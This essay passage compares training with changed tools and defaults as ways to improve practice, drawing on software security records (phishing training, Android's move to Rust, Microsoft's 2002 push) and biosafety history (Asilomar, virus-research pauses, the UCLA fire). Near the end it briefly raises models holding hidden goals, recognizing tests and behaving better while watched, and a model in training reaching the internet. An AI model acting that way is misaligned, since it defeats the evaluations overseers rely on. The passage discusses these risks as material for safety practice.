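Most AI practitioners have never had this kind of leverage. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military use, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Many wanted to act but could not afford to lose their income, or needed the job to keep a visa. Others had incentives to ship the product. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns.

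People who had chosen to talk about ethics probably had more concerns than the average engineer, so the study is weak evidence of how common such concerns are. It is better evidence of what happens once an engineer has one. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training should do more than help engineers spot problems, and that engineers need collective power to act on them. A petition with a thousand names provides some of that power, because a junior engineer on a visa takes less risk as one of many signatories than as the only person objecting in a meeting.

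Raising a problem is a personal risk even for employees whose job is AI ethics. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. Like the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed, these workers struggled to make ethics a priority amid product launches and to show their worth in performance measures. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Their employers had published principles but left individuals to bear that personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalized groups.

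These interviews took place before the events of 2026, and safety researchers at frontier companies now have a stronger position than ethics specialists had then. How hard an employee is to replace still matters for anyone choosing whom to persuade. An employee who is hard to replace may be able to delay a release, while others may need the support of a rule, a sympathetic manager or many colleagues.

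SB 53 may eventually produce better evidence on ordinary objections. The law requires the largest developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, update them on the company's response, and regularly inform senior officers and directors. A regulator or trusted researcher with access to the records could count how many reports led to a further test, a delay or no change, and compare how companies handled similar concerns from senior and junior staff.

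## Whether training people or changing their tools does more: the record in software security

If practitioners mostly lack knowledge or concern, conversations and courses should change their behavior. If their working conditions matter more, better tools and defaults should change their behavior even when nobody's mind changes. AI companies have seldom tried both on the same problem and counted the results. Software companies have tried for more than two decades to get people to take security seriously, and many publish counts of the flaws that reach their customers.

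### Phishing training at a hospital system

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an experiment on this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organization sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page, or to a comparison group that saw only an error message after clicking.

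Across the ten emails used, about 12 percent of employees in the trained groups clicked, compared with just under 14 percent of the comparison group, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for which emails people had received and how often they had clicked before, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent.

The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. An attacker may need only one click, so 17 fewer clicks per thousand emails is little protection.

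Every employee also had to take a security course once a year. People who had finished it in the past month were about as likely to click as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The timing wasn't randomized, but for most people it depended on when they were hired, which has little to do with how careful they are.

Part of the explanation is that people hardly looked at the training pages. More than half of the visits ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of the sessions. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking afterward than those who received one and didn't finish it. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, although people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such improvement. The experiment is therefore a good test of training as employers deliver it, but not of what an attentive person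 could learn.

An earlier study was more discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training pages didn't help and could even make people more susceptible. However, employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new attacks quickly. In a later, smaller experiment led by Lain, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than an email warning people about the consequences of failing again, so the reminder may have mattered more than the content of the training.

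Ho and colleagues suggest that an organization with limited money would do better to spend it on technical protection. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website can protect someone who has already been fooled by a phishing email.

### What developers do when nobody mentions security

Experiments on developers are closer to the question about AI practitioners than experiments on hospital staff, who don't write software. Several have used the same task, storing users' passwords. Developers should store a password only as the output of a hash function, a calculation that is very hard to reverse. If they store it as the user typed it, anyone who steals the database can log in.

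Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues began a series of studies with *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), which asked 20 computer science students to program the registration page of a social network. The researchers told half of the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy a programming interface was to use. Half of the students worked in a framework with built-in support for secure storage, which they had to switch on. The others had to write the protection themselves. *Don't Blame Developers!* describes the design of the whole series.

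The researchers later extended the study to 40 students. Of the 20 told to store passwords securely, 14 tried to do so. Two of the other 20 tried, and neither succeeded. Ready-made support that students had to switch on didn't help those who weren't thinking about security, which is a problem for a simple version of the view that tools come first.

Many of the students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a company. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) therefore hired freelance developers online for a similar task. They found that the freelancers also tended not to store passwords securely unless asked. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that some didn't do so even when asked, and that many of the methods they believed to be secure fell well short of good practice.

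The one-sentence instruction taught the students nothing about hashing and worked more like a requirement from a client. Ignorance of the problem can't have been what stopped most of the students who responded to it, since they recognized what to do once someone asked. But six of the 20 students who were given the instruction still didn't try, and the freelancers' outdated methods show that some people also need to learn how to do it.

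### Workshops with development teams

The best case for working with people comes from Charles Weir of Lancaster University, who wanted to help teams without a security expert. In *Promoting Developer Security*, Weir, Blair and colleagues proposed six hours of facilitated workshops over three months. They tried the program in three organizations and concluded in *Interventions for Software Security* (2019) that it could lastingly improve the security of the code a team delivered. An earlier summary, *Developer Cyber Essentials* (2018), put the facilitator's total effort at less than two days.

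In a larger set of trials, Weir, Becker and Blair tested workshops with 88 developers in eight organizations. With very little guidance, teams worked out who might attack their software and how. They then looked for ways to present possible improvements to product managers, who decide what a team works on. After the workshops, teams were better at identifying security problems and getting managers to prioritize them. The workshops worked best when the group knew little about security, and when the team's own leader ran them.

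Unlike a phishing page, these workshops have the team discuss its own product, include the people who will have to do the work, and end with proposals for someone who can approve them. The "sticky stories" in the study by Nahar and colleagues had a similar advantage because they were about each participant's own system.

This evidence is weaker than the hospital evidence. The three-organization study was action research, in which researchers help bring about the change they are studying, and the trials had no randomly assigned comparison group of similar teams without workshops. Organizations that agree to take part probably already want to improve. Workshops look promising as a way to start a practice, but the results don't show how many flaws a workshop prevents.

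### Encrypted web traffic

Encryption stops anyone between a website and its visitor from reading or changing what they exchange. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a file that lets the browser check it has reached the genuine site. Owners once had to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to renew them. Security experts had urged owners for years to encrypt their sites, but most small sites still didn't offer encryption.

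In December 2015, a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt opened a service that issued certificates free and let software install and renew them. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Data from the Firefox browser, which Let's Encrypt published, show how much changed:

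| Date | Share of page loads that were encrypted |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | About 40% |
| Start of 2017 | 46% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

The fastest growth, 21 percentage points in one year, came when free certificates and the first warnings were both in place. The data can't separate their effects. Google had also favored encrypted sites slightly in its search results since 2014, and large sites were encrypting their traffic anyway. Still, many small sites became encrypted without their owners making a decision. In 2016, for example, WordPress.com switched on encryption for all the sites it hosted, which a course for their owners could hardly have achieved.

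### Safer languages in Android

The longest series of figures on a change of tools comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory it should not. Attackers can use these errors to take control of a device. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent nearly all of them automatically. Around 2019, the Android team began to write more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone.

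Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, give these figures:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Below 20% |

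The number of memory-safety flaws is a better guide than their share of all flaws, which also falls if other kinds become more common. Judging by the figures, other flaws roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, from about 70 to about 150. But the number of memory-safety flaws fell by 84 percent between 2019 and 2024. These flaws tend to be the most dangerous, and in 2022 they made up 86 percent of the flaws Google rated critical.

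Changing only the new code had such a large effect because people gradually find and fix flaws in old code, so most flaws are in recent code. Google models this as exponential decay. If flaws survive for an average of 2.5 years, the share left after five years is e to the power of −5/2.5, or about 14 percent, so five-year-old code has about a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. Once a team stops adding new flaws, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

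Android had no comparison group, and Google acknowledged that other causes were possible. The company had also added tools that detect memory errors or make them harder to exploit. It argued that these couldn't explain the whole decline, because other projects had adopted the same tools without a similar change. Android only began to support Rust in Android 12, so Java and Kotlin must have contributed more to the early part of the decline.

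The difference in memory-safety flaws between languages is too large for a moderate bias to explain. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and its engineers had found one potential memory-safety flaw in that code, before release. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 flaws per million lines. People have had less time to search the Rust code, but that alone would hardly account for a ratio of more than 1,000 to one.

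Engineers also had a self-interested reason to keep using Rust. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Teams chose where to use Rust, so some of the difference may reflect easier projects, although many of the same engineers wrote both languages. The change of tools also created a need for training, because engineers had to learn Rust. Google runs a course on it and is adding material on the roughly 4 percent of code where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks.

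Google reports a similar result for cross-site scripting, a flaw that had persisted despite training. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets a website to run their own code in another visitor's browser. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) explains that developers used to learn complicated rules for handling text that might come from an attacker. Even experts made mistakes, because a large application has hundreds of places where the rules apply. A developer who gets each of 1,000 such places right 99.9 percent of the time still has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake.

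Google then changed its programming frameworks to reject text unless an approved component has made it safe. A large application such as Gmail used to have tens of these flaws a year. All the applications built on the new frameworks now have a low single-digit number combined. This comparison is fairer to training than one with phishing, because Google had already tried education on the same flaw. Developers can't forget to add the protection, as the students did with passwords.

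### Microsoft after the 2002 memo

Google's cases mostly involve one change at a time. At Microsoft, leadership, training, tools and a release check arrived almost together.

The company had already tried working with people. During the development of Windows XP, its Secure Windows Initiative trained teams and helped them review their code and designs, according to CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Michael Howard, a member of the group, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Teams kept asking the same questions, so he and a colleague wrote a book to answer them.

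In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's products and made some customers reconsider using its web server. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him the book. Gates emailed the following Monday that he had read and loved it. In January 2002 he sent all employees a memo that made security a priority. Howard was describing his own part in the change 20 years later, and another executive had been preparing it for months. If Howard is right, a good argument soon after a public failure helped persuade the one person who could stop everyone else's work.

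Gates had more than 8,500 engineers put aside other work for two months to look for flaws in Windows, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process that grew out of this effort. Under this process, engineers take security training every year. Teams do threat modeling, which means listing how an attacker might harm each part of their product, and run tools that scan the code for mistakes. Before release, a security team from outside the product group reviews the software.

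Microsoft counted the security bulletins it issued, each announcing a fix for one or more flaws:

| Product | Before the changes | After the changes | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days after each release |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after an update |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after an update |

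The Windows counts, which cover only the more serious bulletins, are the most useful because they compare both versions at the same age. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives later totals of 62 and 24, a fall of 61 percent instead of 78. Microsoft also moved to monthly updates in 2003, which may have led it to announce more fixes in a single bulletin.

Age is a serious problem for the SQL Server and Exchange counts, since each compares the same product at two ages. If flaws in Exchange had disappeared at the rate in Google's model, the number of bulletins would have halved to three or four over 21 months without any special effort. The remaining drop to one could easily be chance. Lipner and Howard themselves said it was premature to make conclusive claims.

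The timing allows some guesses about what each element contributed:

- **Leadership** made the rest possible. No training group could have stopped 8,500 engineers for two months, and Lipner and Howard say the work would have been much harder without support from the top.
- **Training** alone had not been enough, since Microsoft had offered it before the memo. It may have worked better afterward because whole teams took a half-day course and then immediately used what they had learned.
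- **Tools** found many common mistakes, though people still had to review code for the ones they missed. Settings in the software that turns code into a working program also protected products whose developers knew little about security.
- **The release check** changed which features Windows Server 2003 switched on by default. It can't explain the result for Exchange, because that update came out in mid-2002, before the check existed.

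Microsoft's security staff considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the process, but they didn't back this opinion with a measurement. Threat modeling also doesn't fit neatly under training or tools, because it is a task that teaches people about security while they do their jobs, much like Weir's workshops.

The priority Gates set did not last. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) reports that a US review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" after Chinese government hackers read the emails of senior US officials in 2023. According to GeekWire, the board concluded that the company had "drifted away" from the spirit of the 2002 memo. The breach suggests that a leader's priorities need renewing, whereas a protection built into a programming tool keeps working until someone removes it. The breach doesn't show that Microsoft's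 code had become worse, because the attackers used a stolen digital key to enter an online service.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Changing defaults shows a much larger effect than training, but the evidence for it is less reliable. The hospital ran a large randomized experiment and found that training had a small effect. The cases for defaults have no random assignment and come mostly from companies describing their own successes. A company whose new framework failed would have less reason to publish the figures.

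The problems also differ, because attackers can always write a more convincing email, whereas a programming language can rule out a whole type of mistake. In *Two decades of secure software development*, Poll calls this "shifting down" because the protection moves into the technology beneath an application. Shifting down works only when someone can define the mistake precisely, so neither Rust nor a safer framework stops a developer from giving the wrong employee access to medical records.

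Even with these reservations, the evidence still favors defaults over training. Android's memory-safety flaws fell by 84 percent, and cross-site scripting fell sharply at a company that had already tried teaching people to avoid it. In Cowgill's field experiment, better data also reduced bias more than a reminder did. But students in the passwords experiment ignored a tool they had to switch on, so making a tool available is much less effective than making it the default.

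Somebody also has to choose the default. Android's managers decided to invest in new languages, and Gates had to be willing to delay products. This is a reason to focus persuasion on people who control tools, budgets and schedules, since one of them may affect more code than a course for thousands of engineers.

### AI practices that could become defaults

Security teams usually learn about their failures, because attackers exploit them and outside researchers report them. This can still take years, as the average life of a flaw shows, but it lets companies see whether a change worked. They also often know how to prevent a type of flaw and can build the prevention into a tool. AI safety practices share these advantages to different degrees:

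| Practice | Do failures come to light? | Is there a known fix? | Could it be a default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping models in training off the internet | Usually, if someone monitors the network | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving a model's written reasoning out of its scoring | Only if someone checks what the scoring system receives | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking dangerous requests from users | Often, since people share ways around the filters | Partly | Yes |
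| Testing for dangerous abilities | Not always, since a weak test can miss an ability | Partly | Running the test, but not judging the result |
| Testing for unfair treatment | Slowly, since people rarely see how a system treated others | Partly | Calculating a measure, but not choosing the right one |
| Checking a model for hidden goals | Perhaps not until the model causes harm | No | Not yet |

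The practices in the first two rows are the most similar to memory safety. Engineers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke the rule on scoring by accident, even though their companies had reasons to follow it. More training might have prevented some of those errors, but software that keeps the reasoning from reaching the scoring system would also protect a team that had never heard of the rule.

Testing for dangerous abilities can be only partly automated. A company can set its release system to block any model without test results, much as Microsoft required a security review. But trained people with enough time and authority have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out an ability, and whether a result is serious enough to delay the launch. The same is true of choosing a fairness measure that suits a particular AI system.

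Hidden goals in AI models differ most from the security cases, because a capable model might recognize a test and behave better during it, while a memory error stays the same whether or not anyone is looking for it. Until researchers can reliably detect and correct such goals, they have no method to build into a tool, and progress depends on their skill and judgment.

A default can also handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people. After its September incident, OpenAI could make work stop automatically whenever a model in training reaches the internet, because such a model should never be online. When a model's test results are merely worrying, someone still has to decide whether to stop.

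## Whether a profession changes itself without outside rules: the record in biosafety

At Google and Microsoft, managers could decide which tools engineers used. University biologists mostly choose their own experiments if they can get funding, so their history is a better test of whether concern within a profession can change practice or whether funders and regulators have to step in.

### The pause of 1974 and the rules of 1976

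One of the best examples of an argument changing a scientist's behavior comes from early work on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg consulted other colleagues, found he couldn't rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

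Two years later, other researchers found a simpler method of joining DNA, and it was no longer practical to talk privately with everyone who might use it. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as work with animal tumor viruses and work that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new method and had as much to lose from a pause as anyone.

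Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the pause was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. The pause was also fairly easy to keep because it lasted about seven months, did not restrict most research, and affected a small number of laboratories whose scientists knew one another.

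In February 1975 the scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. The National Library of Medicine puts their number at 150 and Time at 134. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They also agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait. Lawyers at the meeting had warned them that they could be liable if someone got hurt, so concern for the public was probably not their only reason.

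The 1974 letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to have a committee write guidelines. The NIH issued them in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to check that laboratories complied.

Researchers went to some trouble to follow the guidelines. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because the rules required stricter containment than it had at home. Some researchers also broke the guidelines. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. After Martin Cline of UCLA tried a genetic treatment on patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, the NIH took away some of his grant money.

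The pause is good evidence that scientists' own concern can stop work for a while. It provides little evidence about whether concern alone could have kept precautions in place for years, because Berg's group asked for a funder's rules from the start and had them within two years. Congress was also considering laws in the late 1970s, which gave biologists another reason to show that they could act responsibly.

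### What working scientists knew about misuse

Berg and his colleagues mainly feared accidents. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, attention turned to "dual-use" research, well-intentioned work that others could use to cause harm. Earlier that year, Australian researchers had reported that a genetic change unexpectedly made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, deadlier. Biosecurity experts discussed the experiment for years.

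Few other biologists had heard of the mousepox experiment. Dando and Rappert (2005), in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, describe 25 seminars they held at universities, all but one in Britain. They write that it would be extremely unusual for more than 10 percent of an audience to know of the experiment. Participants rarely mentioned that leading journals already had a system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Malcolm Dando's profile on the website of the WFCC, a federation of microbe collections, says the seminars eventually reached more than 2,500 people in 13 countries, with consistent results.

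Many participants argued that restraint was pointless because somebody would do the experiment anyway. When Dando and Rappert confronted this claim directly, the discussion tended to stop. It went better when they first asked people for their reasons, then returned to the claim when someone mentioned a conflicting fact, such as funders' power to decide which research happens. Participants also said they needed publications, and preferably publicity, to win their next grant. The seminars were a way to raise awareness as well as measure it, but Dando and Rappert did not check whether anyone's research changed afterward.

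A survey two years later found more action than these conversations would suggest. The US National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science emailed 10,000 of the association's members in 2007, and 1,570 of them (15.7 percent) completed the questionnaire. According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the relevant question, or 15 percent, had changed their work because they feared that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. (The 1,744 include people who didn't finish the questionnaire.) Some had made several changes:

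| Change | People | Share of the 1,744 |
|---|---|---|
| Talked less about their research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Dropped a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left an area of research altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Changed a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Changed a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
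| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

This surprised most of the committee that ran the survey. The committee polled 59 people at a biosecurity conference in 2008, and 43 of them guessed that fewer than ten American scientists had done anything of the kind.

The 15 percent figure is self-reported, and the respondents probably cared more than most. A quarter of them said they had worked with "select agents", the germs and toxins that the US government controls most tightly, although fewer than 10 percent of American life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Some may have meant work they did before the controls, or misunderstood the term. If nobody who didn't answer had changed anything, the share would be 2.6 percent of those invited. Some of the changes are also of doubtful value. Avoiding certain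 collaborators may reduce a risk, but several respondents' comments suggest they simply distrusted foreigners.

Formal checks changed far less. The American Society for Microbiology's journals screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use risks, and authors modified four. Two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full details of their methods. These figures are consistent with the survey, since most of the changes it found came before there was a manuscript to screen.

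Legal controls had a stronger effect on the people they covered. The National Academies cite an earlier survey about the new select agent regulations, in which all 28 scientists who responded said they had ended at least one project because of the rules. In the 2007 survey, only 24 percent of those who had worked with select agents reported any change out of concern about misuse. The difference is large, although the 28 scientists had strong feelings about the regulations and are not a fair sample. Some of the projects they ended may also have been useful research on vaccines or treatments.

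The most recent survey suggests that biologists think about the risks of their work less often than they say scientists in their field should. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, analyzed answers from 127 researchers at one American university. They asked how often a typical scientist in the field should think about one of three risks (accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the release of dangerous information), and how often the respondents did so themselves. Of the 84 people whose two answers could be compared, 17 met their own standard. For deliberate misuse, two of 31 did.

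Most respondents felt responsible for these risks, so persuading them further that the risks matter would probably add little. But most laboratories never or almost never discussed misuse at meetings, and only seven respondents thought career pressures encouraged people to consider any of the risks. In Bicchieri's terms, these scientists think their colleagues ought to act but rarely see them do it. Seventy percent had received training on accidents, which is generally compulsory, and 13 percent had received training on misuse.

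### Two pauses in virus research

Virus researchers have paused some of their work twice since 2012, once by agreement and once because the US government cut off the money.

By late 2011, two teams, one Dutch and one American, had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then ended it for researchers whose governments had settled on rules. Researchers with American funding had to wait until the United States settled on its own.

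The researchers chose this pause, but they could reasonably expect restrictions if they did nothing, because a US advisory board had just asked journals to withhold details of both experiments. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes how the same dispute led the Swiss Academy of Sciences to invite biologists to help write a code of conduct. The organizers expected the code to make scientists more aware of the issue, a more modest aim than changing their experiments.

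In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that staff might have prevented the year's incidents by following existing procedures. In October, the government stopped funding research likely to make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, although the NIH later exempted ten. It lasted until December 2017, when a case-by-case review replaced it.

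The imposed pause lasted about three times as long as the voluntary one, and it bound scientists who thought it was a mistake. But the government could only ask privately funded researchers to join it, while the voluntary pause applied to anyone who signed, whoever funded their work. Scientists' concern was not the only cause of either pause. The voluntary one followed an advisory board's intervention, and the imposed one followed a series of embarrassing accidents.

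### After the fire at UCLA

Pauses concern a few unusual experiments, but everyday safety depends on habits such as wearing a lab coat. On December 29, 2008, a fire in a UCLA chemistry laboratory fatally burned Sheri Sangji, a research assistant who was not wearing a lab coat. The state fined the university a little over $31,000 (Schonhaut, 2009, *UCLA incurs lab-safety fines*).

In December 2011, prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory. This was believed to be the first American criminal case over an accident in a university laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Prosecutors dropped the charges against the board in 2012. In return, the university agreed to improve safety programs on all its campuses and fund a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, according to the Daily Bruin (2012). Harran made a deal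 in 2014 that included 800 hours of community service. A judge dismissed his case in 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*.

UCLA had begun to change long before the charges. Gibson, Schröder and Wayne (2014), in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident*, report that a team inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops within 30 days of the fire. In 11 laboratories, it found water-reactive chemicals stored directly under the emergency showers, a hazard nobody had noticed for more than a decade. The university made safety training compulsory for everyone in its laboratories, and the number of classes completed rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012.

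Researchers reacted at first with skepticism and resistance. In the fall of 2010 inspectors began to arrive unannounced to check whether people were wearing protective equipment:

| Year | Unannounced inspections | Violations found | Violations per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (from the fall) | 255 | 124 | 49 |
| 2011 | 221 | 52 | 24 |
| 2012 | 898 | 67 | 7 |

Lab coat violations fell from 7 per 100 laboratory groups to 1 per 100 in 2011, and to less than 1 per 100 in 2012. These figures come from unannounced visits and measure observed behavior. The prosecution can't explain the improvement up to 2011, because the charges came in the last days of that year. But researchers knew that the state had fined the university and might take further action.

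Gibson and colleagues worked for UCLA, two of them in its safety office. They had no comparable figures from before the fire and no comparison group. Because training and inspections expanded together, the results don't show which of the two changed behavior. They also did not establish whether accidents became rarer.

In their figures, fewer than 5 percent of UCLA's radiation inspections found a problem serious enough to need another visit within 48 hours. For general laboratory safety, the share was 38 percent in 2010 and still 27 percent in 2012. Federal rules have governed radioactive materials for decades. Radiation laboratories may differ in other ways, but the same university, with the same kind of researchers, did much better where an outside regulator had long been checking.

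### A competition with a safety review

iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells, brings safety rules to people at the start of their careers. It grew from five teams in 2004 to 397 teams with more than 8,000 participants in 2023, according to Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. Students want its medals, and the criteria for winning one include responsible conduct.

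Every iGEM team must submit a safety form twice in each competition and get approval before using anything outside a list of permitted materials and activities. According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, a team that plans to work on a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, must say so or face disqualification. The organizers know that many teams overlook or ignore the rules, so they also check project descriptions for undeclared work. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* adds that a commercial partner screens projects for hazards.

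The review can catch a risky plan before a team carries it out, as Stanford's panel could with grant proposals. It is harder to say whether the review has a lasting effect on students. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* compares how 49 recent iGEM participants and 18 experts assessed the misuse risk of real past projects, but it has no group of similar students who never entered the competition. Greene and colleagues mention research in which experts disagreed widely about how much of synthetic biology has dual-use potential, so it is difficult to say what a well-trained student should conclude.

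iGEM has more than 75,000 alumni. An evaluator could ask the laboratories they later joined for their safety records, and compare them with laboratories that hired other biology graduates of the same age.

### Whether training changes laboratory behavior

Biosafety has required a great deal of training, but there is little evidence on its effects. A 2019 literature review identified 4,031 publications on biosafety, biosecurity and responsible conduct, and examined 326 in full. It found plenty of discussion of leadership, attitudes and principles, but little information on how to measure a laboratory's culture or whether training improves it. The review recommended learning from fields such as nuclear safety.

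Much of the research since then relies on asking people what they do. In *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*, a study from Mogadishu, 98 percent of staff said they wore a lab coat, but only 54 percent knew the correct color for infectious waste bags. *Assessment of biological hazards in a laboratory in Boa Vista, Roraima* found no link between training and the use of protective equipment among about 32 workers in Brazil. All of them said they used lab coats, gloves and masks, so the survey could hardly have found a link.

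*Educational intervention on biosafety with hospital hygiene and cleaning workers* (2025) observed 106 hospital cleaners at work before and after practical workshops, with more encouraging results. Before the workshops, the cleaners washed their hands in 41.7 percent of the observed cases where they should have done so before putting on protective clothing. Afterward, they did so in 75 percent. The study had no comparison group, and the cleaners may have noticed the observers. Handwashing is also much simpler than judging whether an experiment is too dangerous to publish.

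*Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program*, which evaluated a course for laboratory staff from 22 countries, cites a review of 22 studies of workplace safety training. The review found strong evidence that training changes workers' behavior, but not enough to say whether it improves their health. Workplace safety training did better than phishing training, perhaps because a worker who puts on gloves is protecting herself. Consistent with this, compliance at UCLA was highest for gloves, which protect both the researcher and the experiment.

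Training on misuse has no such advantage, because the possible victims are strangers. Greene, Palmer and Relman argue in *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* that most programs teach technical skills and largely ignore whether scientists want to use them. One alternative is to have a whole laboratory discuss its own work. In a randomized trial published in 2020, members of laboratories that did this reported better conversations about research ethics four months later. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) partly repeated that work in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, focusing on how members see the connection between their formal plans for handling data and their daily practice. Both studies measured perceptions, so they don't show whether anyone handled data or authorship differently.

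### Why AI companies are harder to bind

In biology, scientists' concern mattered most when a few respected people used it to get rules written. Berg's group asked the NIH for guidelines, much as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help in 2026. But the NIH was already paying for the research, so it could act at once without a new law, and a biologist who lost its funding could lose her laboratory.

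No public funder has that power over a frontier AI company, which gets its money from investors and customers. Investors could attach safety conditions to their money, but they also want a return. University AI researchers are more like the biologists of 1976, since they need grants and have to satisfy conference rules, but they don't train the most capable models.

Biology had the same gap, because the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. From 1980 the NIH invited those companies to submit their work for review. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* says that unless Congress passes a law, the federal government can still only invite privately funded researchers to take part in its oversight of dual-use research. Legislators can close such a gap. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone working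 with recombinant DNA there to follow safety rules, and California and the European Union have now placed some duties on AI companies.

The biologists of 1974 also had less money at stake. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, did not yet exist. By pausing, the biologists lost some months of research and perhaps the credit for a discovery.

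## Whether changes last when competitors do not follow

When the biologists of 1974 paused their experiments, nearly everyone else able to do that work paused too. A frontier AI company that delays a model can't count on its competitors to do the same, and it may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to any that keep going.

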